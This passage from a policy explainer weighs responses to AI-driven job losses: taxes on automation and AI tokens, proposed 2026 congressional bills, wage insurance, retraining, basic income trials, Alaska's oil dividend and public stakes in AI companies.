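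If Congress left these rates alone, Acemoglu and colleagues would add a tax of about 10% on using machines for tasks that people do relatively well. If an agent does $1,000 of a developer's work for $950, the tax raises its cost to about $1,046 and the firm keeps the developer. If the agent costs $20, the tax adds $2 and the firm uses it anyway. The tax therefore mainly prevents automation that saves little money. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the tax would raise employment by 1.1% and labour's share of income by 1.9 percentage points.

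The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, objects that this argument ignores what people do after a machine frees them from a task. When a supermarket installs self-checkout machines, for example, its cashiers can do other useful work. ITIF (2020) says higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. Both objections are strongest when displaced workers quickly find equally productive work, which they often fail to do in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

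### How large should a tax on automation be?

Two other studies examine a tax on automation as a way to reduce inequality rather than raise employment. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) defines "robots" to include any technology that replaces routine workers and makes other workers more productive. A coding agent would count if it replaced junior developers and made senior ones more productive.

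In one model of a robot tax, the government wants to support routine workers but can see only what people earn, not what they are able to earn. If it gives generous support to everybody who earns $50,000, a highly paid developer could work a few hours a week, earn $50,000 and claim it too. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between routine workers and people like the developer, so cutting hours to claim the support becomes less attractive, and the government can offer more of it. The tax also leads firms to use fewer robots and produce less.

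Rebelo and colleagues find that the best tax rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after and then zero. The tax helps people who chose routine work before they knew machines would take it over. Once they retire, it does more harm than good, because generous support for routine workers would discourage young people from learning other skills. A later government would still be tempted to keep the tax, so the plan works only if people believe the government will end the tax.

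This reasoning fits a 45-year-old developer better than a student choosing a degree today. But it assumes the student knows which skills machines won't replace, and nobody choosing a career in 2026 can be sure of that.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning rely less on a detailed model and more on evidence about how robots have changed wages. They estimate that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value (MIT's *Should we tax robots?*). They show that this tax may shrink as automation spreads and inequality grows, because it depends on how much one more robot would change wages rather than on how unequal wages already are.

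These estimates are for industrial robots and older kinds of automation. If similar rates applied to the ten-developer firm's $100,000 AI bill, the tax would be between $1,000 and $3,700 a year, far too little to stop the firm from dismissing two people to save $200,000. The 10% tax is larger because it is meant to offset a tax system that discourages employment.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) examines AI that takes over office work. Taxing this AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs, which could happen soon, according to the paper.

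### Taxing tokens

Taxing automation requires defining it. Marwala (2018), in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation*, argues that robots are hard to define and that taxing them amounts to raising corporate tax. Supporters of an AI tax reply that suppliers already count tokens to bill their customers (The American Prospect).

Congressman Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, would tax companies on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher (Casar's House office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. The rate would be 2% of token value or 3% of sales while unemployment is low, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, and would rise with unemployment.

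At 3%, the tax would raise $2.4 billion from $80 billion of annual AI revenue, roughly Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026. That would fund 40,000 jobs at $60,000 each. If suppliers passed the whole tax on, a software firm that spends $856 a month on AI for each developer would pay about $26 more per developer each month. So the tax would neither stop many layoffs nor fund a large jobs programme unless unemployment pushed the tax rate up. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings also think a tax on AI would achieve far less than its supporters hope, and prefer a broader reform of how the United States taxes capital (Leddy).

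Basing the tax on value rather than token counts prevents suppliers from lowering it by dividing text into fewer tokens. But the tax applies equally to a developer who uses AI to learn a new language and to a firm that uses agents to replace its staff. For models with openly available weights, the company running the model would pay only if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Somebody would then have to establish why each job disappeared, which Kickstarter and its union already dispute.

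Other proposals in Congress would tax AI less directly.

| Proposed by | What would change | Where the money would go | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar | Tax on token value or AI revenue | Public jobs programme | Introduced in August, sent to two committees |
| Andrea Salinas | Tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centres | Housing, public lands, clean-up and infrastructure | Introduced in August |
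| Ron Wyden | Tax on data-centre operators' receipts and an end to their tax breaks | Mainly people harmed by AI | Draft published in August |
| Mark Warner | End of immediate deductions for data centres | No specific use | Introduced in July |
| Mark Kelly | Taxes on technology companies | Fund to address job losses | Proposed in September |

Leddy describes the middle three proposals, and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes Kelly's. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 per American. None of these proposals has become law, and any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

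### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If it covered half, a developer whose salary fell from $150,000 to $120,000 would get $15,000 a year. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards people for taking a new job quickly.

The United States had a small wage insurance scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade. It covered people aged 50 or over, paid half the gap between their old and new wages up to $10,000 over two years, and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the scheme paid for itself. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Most developers would have earned too much to qualify,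 and graduates who never got a first job would have had no old wage to insure.

The evidence on retraining is mixed. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found that workers displaced by trade who got retraining earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the annual benefit had disappeared by the end. But a large randomised evaluation of American job programmes, published by the research organisation Mathematica in 2017, found that access to training funds did not raise earnings within 30 months. Retraining developers is particularly risky if AI then takes over the work they retrain for.

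Senator Brian Schatz recently proposed giving displaced workers income support and health coverage while they retrain (Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*). A recent bipartisan House bill would instead give employers a tax credit for training staff to use AI (Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future*), which would not help people they have already dismissed.

### What a basic income would cost

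A universal basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. It would reach dismissed developers and unemployed graduates without anyone having to prove that AI was the cause.

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly 10% of GDP. The net cost would be lower, because a well-paid developer might get $12,000 and pay $12,000 more in tax. But the gains from coding assistants alone could not fund these payments. If developers produced 13.7% more for the same pay, their employers would gain about $114 billion. Even if the government took all of that, it could pay each adult only about $430 a year.

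The largest recent American trial, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. The drop in work is partly a success for anyone who wants automation to reduce toil, though critics of basic income see it as a drawback. In a Finnish trial in 2017 and 2018, unemployed people who could keep €560 a month after finding a job worked slightly more than others, but a change in benefit rules during the trial makes the result harder to interpret.

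Neither trial shows what would happen if everyone received the money and also paid higher taxes to fund it. Too few people in any one place received the money for either trial to show whether wages or rents would change.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state owned the land under its largest oilfield, and in 1976 voters amended its constitution so that at least a quarter of mineral royalties would go into a permanent fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, so the dividend doesn't depend only on that year's oil price.

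Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began. It found no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked less, while others found jobs because residents spent their dividends locally. That second effect would not show up in a trial with recipients scattered across many places.

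Alaska's experience also shows that owning a public fund doesn't guarantee residents a particular share of its income. The fund was worth roughly $80 billion in 2025, and the state now draws about 5% of its value each year. Less than a fifth of that draw goes to the dividend, and most of the rest pays for public services. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have paid, and politicians have argued over its size ever since.

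### Public stakes in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would give the public half of each of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. His Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% dividend could pay every American over $1,000 a year. Existing shareholders, including employees paid partly in stock, would bear the cost. A seven-member commission would also use the public's shareholder votes to block decisions it considered harmful.

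Donald Trump's administration has discussed having AI companies give up stakes voluntarily. OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested to the administration in 2025 that AI companies donate stock to a fund that pays citizens (Quartz). OpenAI formally proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 and has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Another idea is to put AI stock into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025 (eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*). Anthropic says it is exploring a "digital dividend" funded by taxes, according to Traders Union's *U.S. weighs options to take AI stakes as sector profits surge*.

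These funds differ greatly in size. The table assumes OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, the top of the range it was reportedly seeking for its stock-market listing.

| Fund | Value | Value per resident | A 5% payout per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's fund in 2025 | about $80 billion | $108,000 | $5,400 |
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $50 billion | $147 | $7 |

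A 5% payout from the Sanders fund would also require $350 billion a year in cash. Some AI companies don't make a profit (Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026), so the fund might have to sell shares every year, which would lower their price and reduce the public's stake. Alaska's fund holds thousands of investments, but this one would own only AI companies, so the dividend would halve if their value did. Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses, but that is true only in that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares.

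Public ownership also gives the government a conflict of interest. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, giving the government a financial reason to help the company grow (Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026), even when it ought to regulate the company or encourage competitors. Oversight is another weakness. A special inspector general and a congressional panel monitored the bank stakes the government bought during the 2008 financial crisis, but no equivalent body monitors its current stakes in companies (Fortune, 2026).

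The plans have not advanced far. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional, and that the White House had released no details of its own plan by July. In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund (about £7 per person) to invest in domestic AI start-ups, but it is meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI rather than pay citizens.

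### Would AI investment move abroad?

Opponents of the Sanders bill say it would push AI companies to leave the country (The Center Square). Investors who expect to lose half of any successful company might also put their money elsewhere. A one-time tax can't discourage investments already made, but it could discourage new ones unless investors believe it won't be repeated. Voluntary stakes avoid this problem, though companies are unlikely to give away much.

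The Tax Foundation similarly objects to ending deductions for American data centres, because companies could build them overseas. It would rather tax the resulting profits (Leddy). A profit tax partly addresses the objection to taxing AI at all, because if companies can deduct the full cost of their investments, the tax falls mainly on unusually high returns and most worthwhile projects remain worthwhile. But companies can also move profits to countries with lower taxes, for instance by having a subsidiary there own their software and charge the rest of the company for using it.

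A tax on sales is harder to avoid by moving servers. If the United States taxed AI services sold to American customers, a supplier would still owe the tax after moving its servers to Canada. A software firm could move its developers abroad and buy the AI there, but a tax of 3% on its AI bill would give it little reason to.

A country that buys its AI from abroad can tax the profits of the firms that use it, but usually very little of the supplier's profit. If a French software firm pays an American supplier $100,000, a French tax on the sale would raise money wherever the supplier kept its profits. But if the supplier faced strong competition, it would probably pass most of the tax on to the French firm. France would also risk retaliation, since the American government has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American digital services. A French public fund could buy shares in the American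 supplier instead, but it would have to pay the market price, which already includes the profits investors expect.
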